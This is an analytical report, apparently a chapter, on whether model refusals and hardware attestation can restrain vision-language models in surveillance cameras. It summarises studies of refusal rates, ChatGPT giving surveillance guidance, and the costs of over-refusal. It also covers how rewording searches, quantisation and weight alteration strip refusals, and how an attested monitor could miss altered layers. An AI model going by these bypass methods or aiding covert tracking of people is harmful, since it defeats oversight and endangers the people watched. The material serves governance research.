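A model produces a refusal in the same way as any other answer, one token at a time. Safety training makes openings such as "Sorry" more probable after a harmful request, and openings such as "Sure" less probable. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the combined probability of a set of refusal words after each layer, or successive stage of computation, of LLaVA-v1.6-13B, an open-weight VLM. For harmful inputs, this probability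 rose from 0.05% at layer 12 to 19.6% at layer 37, while for harmless inputs it stayed below 2.5%. Because a refusal depends on such probabilities, anything that shifts them can add or remove one.

### Plain requests for help with surveillance

Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested whether ChatGPT would help people plan surveillance. In May 2026, Hussain entered 55 plain, text-only requests on the public website without logging in, each in a new session, and read every answer. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the requests (60%).

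ChatGPT helped with six of the seven requests about infrastructure, such as camera networks, and with all four that combined several kinds of surveillance. The answers included a city camera layout for maximum coverage and a hardware plan for running face recognition on 500 video feeds at once. For a request about monitoring drivers, ChatGPT recommended a board from the Jetson Orin family described earlier. Eleven of the 55 requests concerned disinformation and censorship, and ChatGPT helped with only four of those. It helped with 29 of the other 44, or about two-thirds.

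Hussain developed the requests by trial and error to find out what kinds of help ChatGPT could give, and one person judged the answers. The 60% therefore applies only to these requests and isn't a general rate. Refusals are also hard to count. One answer began by declining to help identify or suppress dissidents, but then described how a system would combine cameras, face recognition and phone data to find protest organisers.

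Models refuse more often when the aim of a request is explicit. In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), Hall tested five leading models on 138 text-only scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian governments. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini resisted most. xAI's Grok complied with half of them and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. For instance, ChatGPT declined to build a system for disrupting protests and identifying their organisers by face recognition. Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human ratings.

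Hussain and Hall may have tested different versions of ChatGPT, but the wording of their requests probably explains much of the difference in their results. A request to identify protest organisers makes the victims and the harm explicit, whereas a request for face recognition on 500 cameras could come from an airport.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, adapted 96 of Hall's requests and tested ten models, again in text only. Twelve of the requests concern building a surveillance state, and the others cover topics such as military coups and election manipulation. On a selection of 58 requests, the refusal rates of eight large models ranged from 20.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 96.6% for Doubao, a Chinese model. GPT-5.5 refused 89.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 87.9%. These rates combine surveillance with the other topics, so they are only a rough guide to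 how the models treat surveillance. All eight models refused the political requests less often than other harmful requests of similar severity, such as requests for help with hacking.

Developers can raise these rates. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that Anthropic now uses the test to train and evaluate Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on it. Hall wants to keep future scenarios secret because a model trained on a test may do better on it than on requests it has never seen. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so this training doesn't affect a camera that runs Qwen.

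The developer also decides whom a model's refusals protect. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked models for help with lawful political activities, such as organising a petition or writing an opinion piece, changing only the country in each request. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China and 24.0% of those set in other countries. A model like this, used in a Chinese city, could refuse to help someone organise a demonstration but still describe the marchers to the police.

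Some of the refusals in these tests may have come from filters on the developers' servers, which a local copy of the model would lack. Liu and colleagues say their experiments couldn't distinguish these refusals from ones trained into the model's weights, and Hussain's and Hall's tests of hosted models couldn't either.

### Questions about people in pictures

The tests so far used only text, but a camera's VLM also receives pictures. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 50 VLMs on personal information in images. Its dataset contains 1,119 images and 40 invented people, each with linked faces, names, addresses and other private details. In some tasks, the model must read such details from a picture. In others, it must decide whether two pictures show the same person, or match a known fact to the right individual across several images.

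Sun and colleagues report that 60% of widely used VLMs could link information to individuals, with up to 80% accuracy. One of the strongest, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, averaged 0.874 out of 1 on the linking tasks. It is an open-weight model that could run on a local server. Much smaller models were good at reading details. Qwen3-VL-4B, which fits on an entry-level board after quantisation, extracted private information from the English material exactly right 47.3% of the time, compared with 48.4% for GPT-5 and 43.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

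The scoring counts a refusal as a failed task, so a low score can mean that the model refused or that it couldn't do the task, but a model can earn a high score only by answering. The results are strong evidence that many VLMs will link private facts to a person when asked. They are weaker evidence about street cameras, because the collection includes material such as identity documents and medical records, which a street camera would rarely capture. Sun and colleagues also found that safety training worked unevenly across languages and types of information, so an operator who gets a refusal in English might get an answer in Chinese.

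### The gap between a request and its purpose

Even a model that refused every request to track someone could still be useful for tracking. Suppose the operator of a street camera enters the instruction "Describe each person's clothing and give the time". Given that sentence and a frame, the model answers "green jacket, red rucksack, 14:02". A shopping centre would need the same information to find a lost child. A separate program collects the answers from fifty cameras, runs an ordinary database search for a green jacket and a red rucksack, and sorts the results by time. This gives the police one person's route across the city, though nobody asked the VLM to follow anyone.

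A model can base a refusal only on the text of the request, the image and any accompanying instructions. These usually don't show the purpose of the request, which depends on the program that uses the answers and the plans of the people who run it. Models that only score how well images match phrases, like the one in Hikvision's AcuSeek recorder, can't refuse.

Hall tested this gap with computer code. In the hardest scenarios, the request was a routine programming job, and only the surrounding code revealed what the project was for. All five models complied almost every time, including the two that had resisted every direct request. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in the database of a social credit system without questioning the system's purpose. In one of the rare refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 turned down a request to improve a program for finding dissidents and disrupting their activities.

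In those scenarios, the model could read the purpose, and Hall judged that it wasn't subtle. A VLM in a camera has much less evidence of the operator's purpose. A developer could train it to ask why the operator wants a description, but a model in an offline camera couldn't check the operator's answer.

Training the model to refuse anything suspicious would make it refuse legitimate requests too. Hall wants models to be more aware of the systems they work on, but also presents the opposing view that the same request can describe legitimate administration or repression, and that a model that refused whenever misuse was possible would be useless for most institutional work. Hussain makes a similar point about methods for profiling people from public sources, which both journalists and stalkers use.

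An operator whose request is refused can also reword it, and on an offline recorder can keep trying without anyone else knowing. Liu and colleagues tested rewording on a separate set of 144 political requests, using an automated search that could try up to 64 versions of each. In preliminary results, the search got past 74.5% of the Chinese-developed models' refusals in English. The models that refused most often at first were not the hardest to get around.

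### What compression does to refusals

Developers mostly do safety training at full precision, before anyone compresses the model for a small device. Quantisation, which stores the parameters with fewer bits, then changes their values slightly. These changes may hardly affect ordinary answers but still alter whether the model refuses a request when it was about equally likely to refuse or comply.

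Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, tested six text-only models on the same 100 harmful prompts before and after compression. They report how many prompts went from refused to answered, and how many changed outcome in either direction. The difference is the number of prompts that went from answered to refused.

| Model at 4 bits | Refusals lost, out of 100 prompts | Refusals gained |
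|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that compression "systematically degrades guardrails", but their 4-bit counts look less one-sided, since five of the six models gained at least as many refusals as they lost. The method is also crude. A program counted any answer containing a word such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so a helpful answer with a warning attached would count too. Some of the changes in both directions may therefore be changes of phrasing. The lost refusals could still matter, because an operator can use any answer the model previously refused to give, even if it now refuses other requests.

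Another way to shrink a model is pruning, which removes the parameters that seem to matter least. When Li and colleagues removed 20% of the parameters, the models stopped refusing between 2 and 14 of the 100 prompts. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, had the worst result.

Elluru and colleagues used images, which made their test closer to a camera's situation. The test contains 420 harmful inputs, each paired with a harmless counterpart. In some the harm is in the text, in others it is in the picture, and in 44 it is in words written inside the picture. They ran the test on LLaVA-v1.6-13B and had another AI model judge whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was coherent. The uncompressed model refused 39.0% of the harmful inputs, and the 4-bit version refused 33.9%.

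Pruning half the model's parameters cut coherent refusals to 22.0%, and another 22.0% of the answers made no sense. Compliance with harmful inputs fell from 61.0% to 56.1%, so measuring compliance alone would have made the model look safer when it had only become worse at answering.

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss from quantisation. The team gave 313 dangerous text-only prompts to four ordinary models at full precision and at 4 bits. All three teams used the same 4-bit number format, so the format alone can't explain why their results differ.

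| Model | Input | Refused at 16 bits | Refused at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B (Elluru and colleagues) | Text and images | 39.0% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Prosvirnin and colleagues) | Text | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B (Prosvirnin and colleagues) | Text | 75.4% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (Prosvirnin and colleagues) | Text | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Prosvirnin and colleagues) | Text | 38.3% | 40.3% |

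Prosvirnin and colleagues also detected refusals by their wording, but they checked the answers with a separate model trained to score how harmful a response is. At 4 bits, the share of harmful answers stayed the same in two of the four models and fell slightly in the other two. Measurements taken inside the three Qwen models before they began to answer suggested they were slightly more ready to comply with dangerous prompts, but this shift didn't appear in their answers.

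Quantisation to 4 bits seems to change refusal rates by a few percentage points, up or down depending on the model, while heavy pruning does more damage. The choice of model matters much more. On the same prompts, Gemma 2 9B refused more than twice as often as Qwen3-1.7B, whether or not it was quantised. None of these three studies tested surveillance requests on a VLM small enough for a camera, so they give only indirect evidence about that case.

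### How an image changes refusals

A camera's VLM gets a picture with every request, and the picture alone can change how often it refuses. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 17 open-weight VLMs 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, each first as text alone and then with a plain white image attached. They tested models that have an optional reasoning mode with it on and off, which gave 22 settings in all. The white image made the models clearly stricter in ten settings and clearly looser in seven.

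| Model | Harmless requests refused: text only | With blank image | Harmful requests refused: text only | With blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 46.9% | 61.3% | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (one safety-tuned version) | 20.9% | 4.8% | 61.8% | 29.3% |

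A model can refuse more because it has become more cautious, or because it has become better at recognising harm. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. Then

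*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

*d′* measures how well the refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *c* is the refusal threshold, and a lower value means that the model refuses more requests of both kinds. The white image made Qwen3-VL-2B much more cautious, lowering *c* from about −0.52 to −1.25, and somewhat worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, lowering *d′* from about 1.5 to 1.2.

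An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as a white rectangle in most settings, so the presence of an image mattered more than what it showed. However, none of the requests referred to the image, and the effect might be different for one that did, such as a question about a crowd in the picture. Whether an image made a model refuse more or less often was hard to predict from the model's family. The standard 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL refused more often, while the version trained to reason before answering refused less often.

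Given these results, all the text-only tests described above are a weaker guide to how models behave on devices with cameras. A device maker could choose Pixtral-12B because it refused nearly half of the harmful requests in a text-only test, then find that it refuses only a quarter of them when images are included.

### What over-refusal costs a device maker

Unexpected refusals are more likely to produce complaints than unexpected compliance. Suppose a care home uses a camera with a VLM to check every few seconds whether anyone is lying on the ground. If the model outputs a refusal to comment on people in images, software that looks for the word "yes" will treat it as a "no", and nobody will come to help a person who has fallen. The device maker then has to work out which wording triggers the refusal, and may have to repeat the work whenever it changes models.

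The 74.1% refusal rate for Qwen3-VL-2B comes from requests chosen because they sound risky, so everyday camera questions should trigger far fewer refusals. Even a low rate adds up when a device sends requests continuously. At 450 descriptions an hour, which one 8 GB board achieved, refusing 1% of requests would leave four or five descriptions missing every hour. Zhang and colleagues note that an operator who had tested the model with text alone wouldn't have anticipated the problem.

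Models that refuse more dangerous prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. In tests by Prosvirnin and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B refused 95.8% of dangerous prompts and 14.7% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Qwen3-8B refused 75.4% of the dangerous prompts and 4.1% of the harmless ones. A device maker loses sales when its cameras refuse harmless questions, but people on the street bear most of the harm when the cameras answer questions about them. The maker therefore has a commercial reason to choose a model that rarely refuses, or to remove the refusals from the one it has.

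### Whether refusals can survive deliberate changes

Anyone who holds a model's weights can easily remove its refusals. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a published copy of Qwen3-4B that somebody had altered to do this. The original refused 70.6% of the 313 dangerous prompts and gave harmful answers to 4.8%, while the altered copy refused none and gave harmful answers to 90.4%. Quantising the altered copy to 4 bits didn't restore any refusals.

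A device maker doesn't need the skill to remove a model's refusals if it can download a copy that someone else has altered. The Heretic project published such copies of Llama until Meta sent a legal notice. A licence may forbid removing refusals, as Meta's does, but the maker of a closed product can remove them without publishing anything that the model's developer could find.

Refusals would be a stronger restraint if training could make them survive deliberate changes to the weights. None of the experiments described here tested such training on a VLM, so they don't show whether it works. Li and colleagues suggest a more modest goal for future research, developing compression methods that preserve safety behaviour as well as accuracy. Such methods would help device makers keep the refusals but wouldn't prevent them from deliberately removing them.

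### Who still meets a refusal

Refusals still affect people who use a model as they received it. A shopkeeper who buys a recorder with a built-in VLM probably won't replace the model. If he asks for an alert whenever a Black man comes in and the model refuses, he may rephrase the request or give up. Liu and colleagues compare refusals to internet censorship, which deters many people just by making information harder to reach, even though determined users get through.

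Refusals also affect operators of locked products, such as a warehouse security guard or a police officer whose department bought sealed cameras, who can type instructions but can't change the software. The restraint then depends on the device maker, which has to choose a model that refuses prohibited requests, keep the refusals despite complaints that the model also refuses harmless questions, and build a lock that operators can't bypass.

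Device makers, integrators with access to the software and police forces with their own engineers can avoid refusals altogether, because they decide which model the cameras run. The effort of altering the model discourages a shopkeeper but hardly matters to them, because one engineer has to do it only once and every camera in the city can then run the altered copy.

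## What hardware attestation can prove

A developer cannot tell when an engineer has altered its model inside a city's cameras. Remote attestation, a device's signed report of the software it has loaded, could reveal some of these changes. The report comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the device's main operating system, so an engineer who controls the operating system should not be able to forge it.

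### From a key in the chip to a working model

Suppose a developer keeps its VLM's weights secret and gives a camera maker only an encrypted copy. The decryption key stays on the developer's server. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a survey from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, consider this kind of gatekeeping the most useful role for a TEE on an edge device. It works like this:

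1. The chip's manufacturer fixes a private key in the chip, where ordinary software can't read it. The chip uses this key to sign messages, and a matching public key lets anyone check the signatures.
2. When the camera starts, each piece of software measures the next one before running it. The measurement is a hash, a short string computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The developer's server sends the camera a random number, called a challenge.
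4. The TEE signs a report that contains the hashes and the challenge. Because the challenge is new each time, the camera can't reuse a report from before somebody changed its software.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved values.
6. If they match, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can open, and the TEE decrypts the model.

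An engineer would first need the decrypted weights to remove this model's refusals, and the TEE prevents ordinary software from accessing them. If the engineer tampers with the measured software to get them, the hashes change and the server withholds the key. The chip must measure the software in its protected area. Oesch and colleagues warn that a hash from an untrusted application proves little, since the application could send the approved value whatever the camera was running.

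### A licence that runs out

The developer can also make its permission temporary. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri et al., 2025) suggests building an end date or a maximum number of answers into the protected software. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes et al., 2026) presents a working version of the answer limit. The model's provider signs a limit for a particular user, and the TEE stores a counter that only goes up. Every request must carry a signature and a higher number than the last one, and the TEE rejects requests beyond the limit.

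An 8 GB edge board that produces 450 descriptions an hour makes 10,800 a day, so a 30-day licence would allow 324,000. A limit on descriptions suits an offline camera better than an end date, because the operator might set its clock back.

A camera doesn't need a constant connection to enforce a licence. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a paper on governing open-weight models, that hardware can check a licence locally and receive renewals over a network or by physical delivery. A technician could bring the next licence on a memory stick. But if the developer learned of a misuse the day after renewing a 30-day licence, the camera could keep working for another 29 days. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but require more visits. Refusing to renew also doesn't stop anyone from using weights that somebody has already extracted.

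An expiring licence restores part of the power to ban a user, which the developer lost when the model left its servers. The developer still lacks evidence for a ban, because the licensing server receives notice that a certain camera has used up its 324,000 answers, but no record of what anyone asked.

### Models too large for protected memory

Most edge devices use Arm processors, whose standard trusted execution environment (TEE) is called TrustZone. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts TrustZone's protected memory at 10 to 32 MB. A 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs about 2 GB, at least 60 times as much. The processor needs all the weights for every token, so the TEE would have to load the model in pieces, with dozens of loads per token. When Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on text-only language models, it added 473% to the time per token at 4 bits and 626%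 at 8 bits. With a similar slowdown at 4 bits, a vision-language model that takes 7 seconds to describe a frame would take about 40 seconds.

AttestLLM instead runs the model in ordinary memory and uses the TEE for spot checks. Before the device ships, its maker slightly adjusts each layer of the model so that secret test inputs produce a hidden signature, or watermark. After every 100 tokens, the TEE copies in a few randomly chosen layers and tests them. If a signature is wrong, the device blocks the model. For models with 1 billion to 15 billion parameters, the checks increased the time per token by an average of 8% to 9%.

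Someone who changes only a few layers might escape a single check. If a model has *n* layers, *t* of them altered, and the TEE tests *k* at a time, the chance of missing every altered layer is

*p* = C(*n* − *t*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* layers from *a*. After *r* checks the chance falls to *p* to the power *r*. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers. With four of them altered and four tested each time, *p* is 61%, but after ten checks it is only 0.7%. A camera that writes 50 tokens per answer would reach ten checks after 20 answers.

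Zhang and colleagues also retrained an entire 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and every layer then failed the test. This suggests that AttestLLM would detect a copy retrained in the same way to remove its refusals. But they designed it to stop resellers from loading other models onto a vendor's devices, and they assume that the operating system is trustworthy. That assumption fails if a police IT department controls the operating system. AttestLLM also blocks the model locally, without reporting to anyone outside.

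Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture also removes the memory limit, by creating protected virtual machines, called realms, that can use much more of the device's main memory. In the design that Abdollahi and colleagues tested, a realm attests itself to the model's provider and then receives the entire model. They ran eight models, the largest a 1.1-billion-parameter chatbot in a 2 GB realm. The realms executed at most 22% more instructions than ordinary virtual machines. No compatible chip existed at the time, so the team used Arm's simulator, which counts instructions accurately but can't predict running times.

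VLMs on edge boards usually run on a graphics processor (GPU) or another accelerator, which also needs protection. Oesch and colleagues point out that measuring the main processor proves nothing about an accelerator attached to it. Running the model on the main processor instead could be very slow. Gomes cites tests with Intel's TEE technology in which GPUs ran language models an average of 12 times as fast as ordinary processors.

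VECODI is designed for much smaller devices. Kiri and colleagues tested it on a microcontroller with 64 KB of protected memory, using a 76 KB image classifier. A 2 GB VLM is about 26,000 times as large, so their speed measurements are little help in predicting how fast a street camera would run one. Its proofs are more relevant. Ordinary attestation shows which software a device has installed, while VECODI's "proof of execution" shows that a particular program ran from start to finish and gave a particular result. The TEE signs the program, the model's identity, the program's public settings, the result and the counter together. An outsider can verify the proof without seeing the picture.

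| Prototype | Models and hardware | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| AttestLLM | Text models of 1 to 15 billion parameters on an Arm board with 16 GB of memory | 8% to 9% more time per token |
| Arm realms (Abdollahi and colleagues) | Image, speech and text models of up to 1.1 billion parameters in a simulator | At most 22% more instructions |
| VECODI | 76 KB image classifier on a microcontroller | 0.83 ms (0.07%) per result, plus 230 ms to sign a proof |

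### Which attackers each defence resists

Oesch and colleagues describe four attacker profiles. An attacker with query access, such as an officer who types prompts, can only choose inputs and see outputs. An attacker with software control, such as a police IT department, runs the operating system. An attacker who has captured the device holds the camera and can attempt physical attacks on it. An attacker with laboratory access also has equipment for opening the chip.

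| Defence | Attackers it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up that accepts only approved software | Software control, device capture | Approved software may itself be harmful |
| TEE isolation | Software control, some device capture | Physical resistance varies by chip |
| Attestation and monitoring | Software control, device capture | Untested inputs and future behaviour |
| Models that work only on one device | Query access, software control and device capture, depending on the design | Someone may reconstruct the model from its answers |
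| Watermarks | None, but they help trace a leak | Private use of a stolen model |

The survey adds that resisting an attacker with a laboratory takes separate physical protection. Researchers have broken the isolation of TrustZone and of a similar Intel technology on particular chips, so Oesch and colleagues advise against assuming that any TEE will stay secure once an attacker has the device. The prototypes don't settle this question, because Kiri and colleagues and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, and AttestLLM assumes that nobody can manipulate the TEE. Ansari (2026), who reviews 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also cautions that systematic testing has kept finding design flaws in small devices' TEEs.

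A city owns its cameras, so its police may have software control and device capture from the start. They may not need either, because an officer with query access can monitor a protest by using the camera as its maker intended. The only defence in the table that addresses query access protects the model from copying, so it would not prevent this monitoring.

### The same report from a dock and a protest

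Attestation identifies the software a camera runs, but the report contains nothing about where the lens points, who reads the answers or why they want them. Suppose a warehouse and a police force buy the same camera with the same approved VLM, and the warehouse uses it to watch a loading dock while the police use it to watch a protest. Both cameras send valid reports with identical hashes, and the server releases the key to both.

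Attestation also does not identify the person in control of a device. Oesch and colleagues describe how hackers reached 150,000 live customer cameras in 2021 after Verkada, a security-camera company, neglected basic protections such as strong passwords. If the hackers did not change the software, the cameras could have passed an attestation check throughout.

An attestation report describes a device's software only at the moment of measurement. Oesch and colleagues call it a snapshot, and note that a correct model in storage doesn't prove that the device used it for a later answer. VECODI provides that proof for individual results, but the proof can be valid whether the model described a pallet or a protester, so it doesn't show that the use was permitted.

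### Adding the prompt to the report

Some cameras need only one prompt. A maker could put "Is anyone within two metres of the forklift?" in the dock camera's measured software, so that changing the prompt would change the hash. The maker could instead add the prompt to the public settings in VECODI's signed proof, which are things like image-processing parameters. A verifier would then learn the exact question behind each answer.

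Police need many prompts, some of them urgently. A court or an independent authority could sign a list of permitted prompts, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) could reject all others without a network connection. For a particular investigation, a judge could allow "person in a red coat" to be used on up to a thousand frames. This would work even on Hikvision's AcuSeek recorder, whose scoring model can't refuse, because the TEE would check the prompt before it reached the model. But an officer looking for a lost child in a yellow raincoat might have to wait for a signature.

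A signed list wouldn't stop people from misusing permitted prompts. The list might permit "Describe each person's clothing and give the time" to help find lost children, but a separate program could combine the answers to trace one person's route across the city. To prevent this, the protected software would have to include the search program and its database. An operator could also move a camera with a permitted "count the people" prompt from the dock to the square. None of the three prototypes restricts what an operator asks, so both the signed list and the protected search program would need new engineering.

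Logs would give officers more freedom, with checks made afterwards. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a signed certificate for every answer, containing the time, the device, the model's identity and hashes of the query and response. Each certificate links to the one before, so editing or removing one breaks the chain. An auditor would check that the security chip is genuine, the signature is valid, the system software is approved, the model is a published one and the response text matches its hash. Vinjam and Narukulla are independent researchers with patents pending, and they describe no prototype.

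Hardware attestation could establish which model produced an answer, but not whether the question was allowed. To make the question checkable, the device could log a hash of the prompt separately from the hash of the image. An auditor could then hash every permitted prompt and look for log entries that match none of them. If an entry didn't match, the auditor could demand the original text and check it against the logged hash.

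Someone outside the police has to audit the log. A thousand cameras making 450 descriptions an hour would add 10.8 million entries a day. Software can compare the hashes, but a person has to investigate the exceptions. The auditor also needs a legal right to the log and a recent copy of it, because the police could otherwise delete the latest entries without leaving a visible break. The model's developer is a poor choice because it may be a foreign company, and a city would have good reasons not to send it a record of police searches. A court or a data-protection authority would be better, if the law gave it the power and the staff.

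### Whose policy the hardware enforces

All three prototypes protect companies. AttestLLM lets a device vendor decide which models may run on its hardware, and the other two protect a model provider's weights from the people who use them. Whoever controls the list of approved hashes decides which models are acceptable, and in a finished camera the device maker usually controls it. The maker could approve a model with no refusals because a police force asked for one. Hikvision makes both the AcuSeek recorder and its model, so attestation could show that a recorder runs what Hikvision intended. If a city used its tender to demand control of the list, the police would be checking their own cameras.

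Withholding a key also works only while the weights are secret. Anyone can download Qwen3-VL or Gemma 4 unencrypted and run it on an ordinary Jetson board without contacting a licensing server. A developer that wanted this kind of control would have to stop publishing its weights and supply them only to attested devices. A locked camera could reject unapproved models, but the police could connect an unlocked computer to the same video feed.

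Gomes answers this kind of objection by citing leaded petrol. Governments let old products remain in use for years while requiring new ones to meet a stricter standard, and the unregulated share shrank. The argument is strongest where users keep needing newer chips, and weaker for street cameras, because boards already on sale can run a useful VLM and nothing requires the police to replace them.

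### Proposals for data-centre chips

More ambitious plans would have chips enforce conditions on their use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip needs a signed licence to work at full speed. A meter on the chip tracks something like clock cycles or arithmetic operations, and when the licensed amount runs out, the chip slows down or stops. Each licence names one device and carries a number higher than the last, so the owner can't reuse it or share it between chips. Ansari reports that one version would reduce an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance.

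O'Gara and colleagues also describe location checks. Servers in known places send challenges to a chip and time the signed replies. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives within one millisecond of the challenge, the chip must be within about 150 km of the server. Several servers can narrow down the area.

A third proposal adds a "guarantee processor", which sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitors everything that goes in or out. It could enforce rules that its controllers update over time. Ansari thinks software-based location checks are feasible in the near term, but guarantee processors still need research. He cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become widespread enough to be useful.

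None of these proposals targets edge chips. O'Gara and colleagues focus on the most advanced AI systems, partly because high-end data-centre chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them would barely affect other users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of high-end chips, to avoid intruding on smaller activities. Gomes's suggested initial rules mostly concern large training runs and the most capable models, and don't restrict how anyone uses a model. Ansari comes closest to addressing the street camera, describing Arm's realms as an "edge case" that might help monitor models on edge devices, but offers no design.

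Moving these mechanisms into cameras would solve only part of the problem. A meter would record about the same amount of arithmetic at the dock and at the protest, so its readings wouldn't distinguish the two uses. A location check needs a network connection and would place the camera in a region, not on a particular street. A guarantee processor is more promising because it could check each prompt against a signed list. But it would have to be cheap enough for a small board, and nobody has yet built one, even for a data centre.

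### Privacy, repair and control by the owner

The same hardware controls can stop police from monitoring a protest or a journalist from filming it. Gomes accepts that governments could use such controls against legitimate activity, and cites a warning that their use is likely to spread beyond its original purpose. He proposes that several independent parties approve any restriction, that tamper-evident logs record each decision, that the rules expire unless renewed, and that civil-society groups have seats on the oversight body. These safeguards suit an international agency better than a camera market in which a single manufacturer holds the keys. Baker and colleagues urge particular caution about verification tools that also serve as enforcement tools. A camera that reports a change to an auditor but keeps working gives its maker less power over the owner, but it also lets police continue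 monitoring the protest.

Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote shutdown is political, because whoever can disable the chips gains leverage over every country that uses them. A city would have the same worry about cameras that a company abroad could switch off. Requiring several countries to approve a shutdown would reduce the risk, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

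Attestation can also make repairs harder. If a shopkeeper fixes a security flaw after the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, the repaired software no longer matches an approved hash and the camera can no longer use its model. Replacing a broken part could have the same effect. O'Gara and colleagues leave open the similar question of how an approved group of chips in a data centre could securely accept replacements. Attestation could cover only the software that handles the model and the prompts, so that owners can change the rest. The manufacturer could also deposit its signing authority with an independent body, which would take over approvals if the company closed or dropped the product. But if owners could approve any software themselves, any owner, including the police, could approve software that ignores the list of permitted prompts.

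An expired licence can be dangerous if it stops a device that people rely on. A care home may depend on a camera to detect when a resident has fallen, and its internet connection may fail just as a renewal is due. Oesch and colleagues warn that interrupting a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack, and say that designers must decide what a disconnected device may keep doing. Gomes would restrict a device that misses a check-in rather than shut it down. The care home's camera could keep answering its approved question about falls indefinitely, but reject any new prompt until someone renewed the licence.

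## What export rules reach

Attestation works only if a device maker is willing to lock its cameras. Export rules can also bind unwilling makers, because a government can punish a company for exporting something without a required licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a licence under the Export Administration Regulations.

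A government could try to keep a street camera that runs a vision-language model away from a foreign police force by controlling the model's weights, the chip that runs them, the finished camera, or any sale to a named buyer. The US has cited surveillance as one reason for its chip controls since October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that foreign military and intelligence services would use advanced AI to track citizens.

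### Published weights

US export rules don't cover "published" software and technology, which roughly means anything the public can obtain and freely pass on. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL qualify because anyone can download them and Apache 2.0 lets people redistribute them. Google therefore doesn't need an export licence when a foreign camera maker downloads Gemma 4.

The only general US rule written for model weights kept this exclusion. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It based the requirement partly on an intelligence assessment that AI could assist human rights violations "such as through mass surveillance". The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

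The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) that whether an open-weight model counted as published would depend on its licence. A licence such as Gemma 3's, which makes people pass on a list of forbidden uses, restricts redistribution more than Apache 2.0 does, so its model has a slightly weaker claim to be published. A developer that tries to restrain surveillance through its licence could therefore face more export regulation than one that doesn't.

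The question would never have come up for a camera-sized model. A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 text models, takes about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Training on images adds operations, but the total would have to grow more than a hundredfold to reach the threshold.

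BIS never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The formal repeal in November 2026 removed the control on weights. A newer US scheme, a voluntary government review of frontier models, reportedly exempts American open-weight models altogether (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

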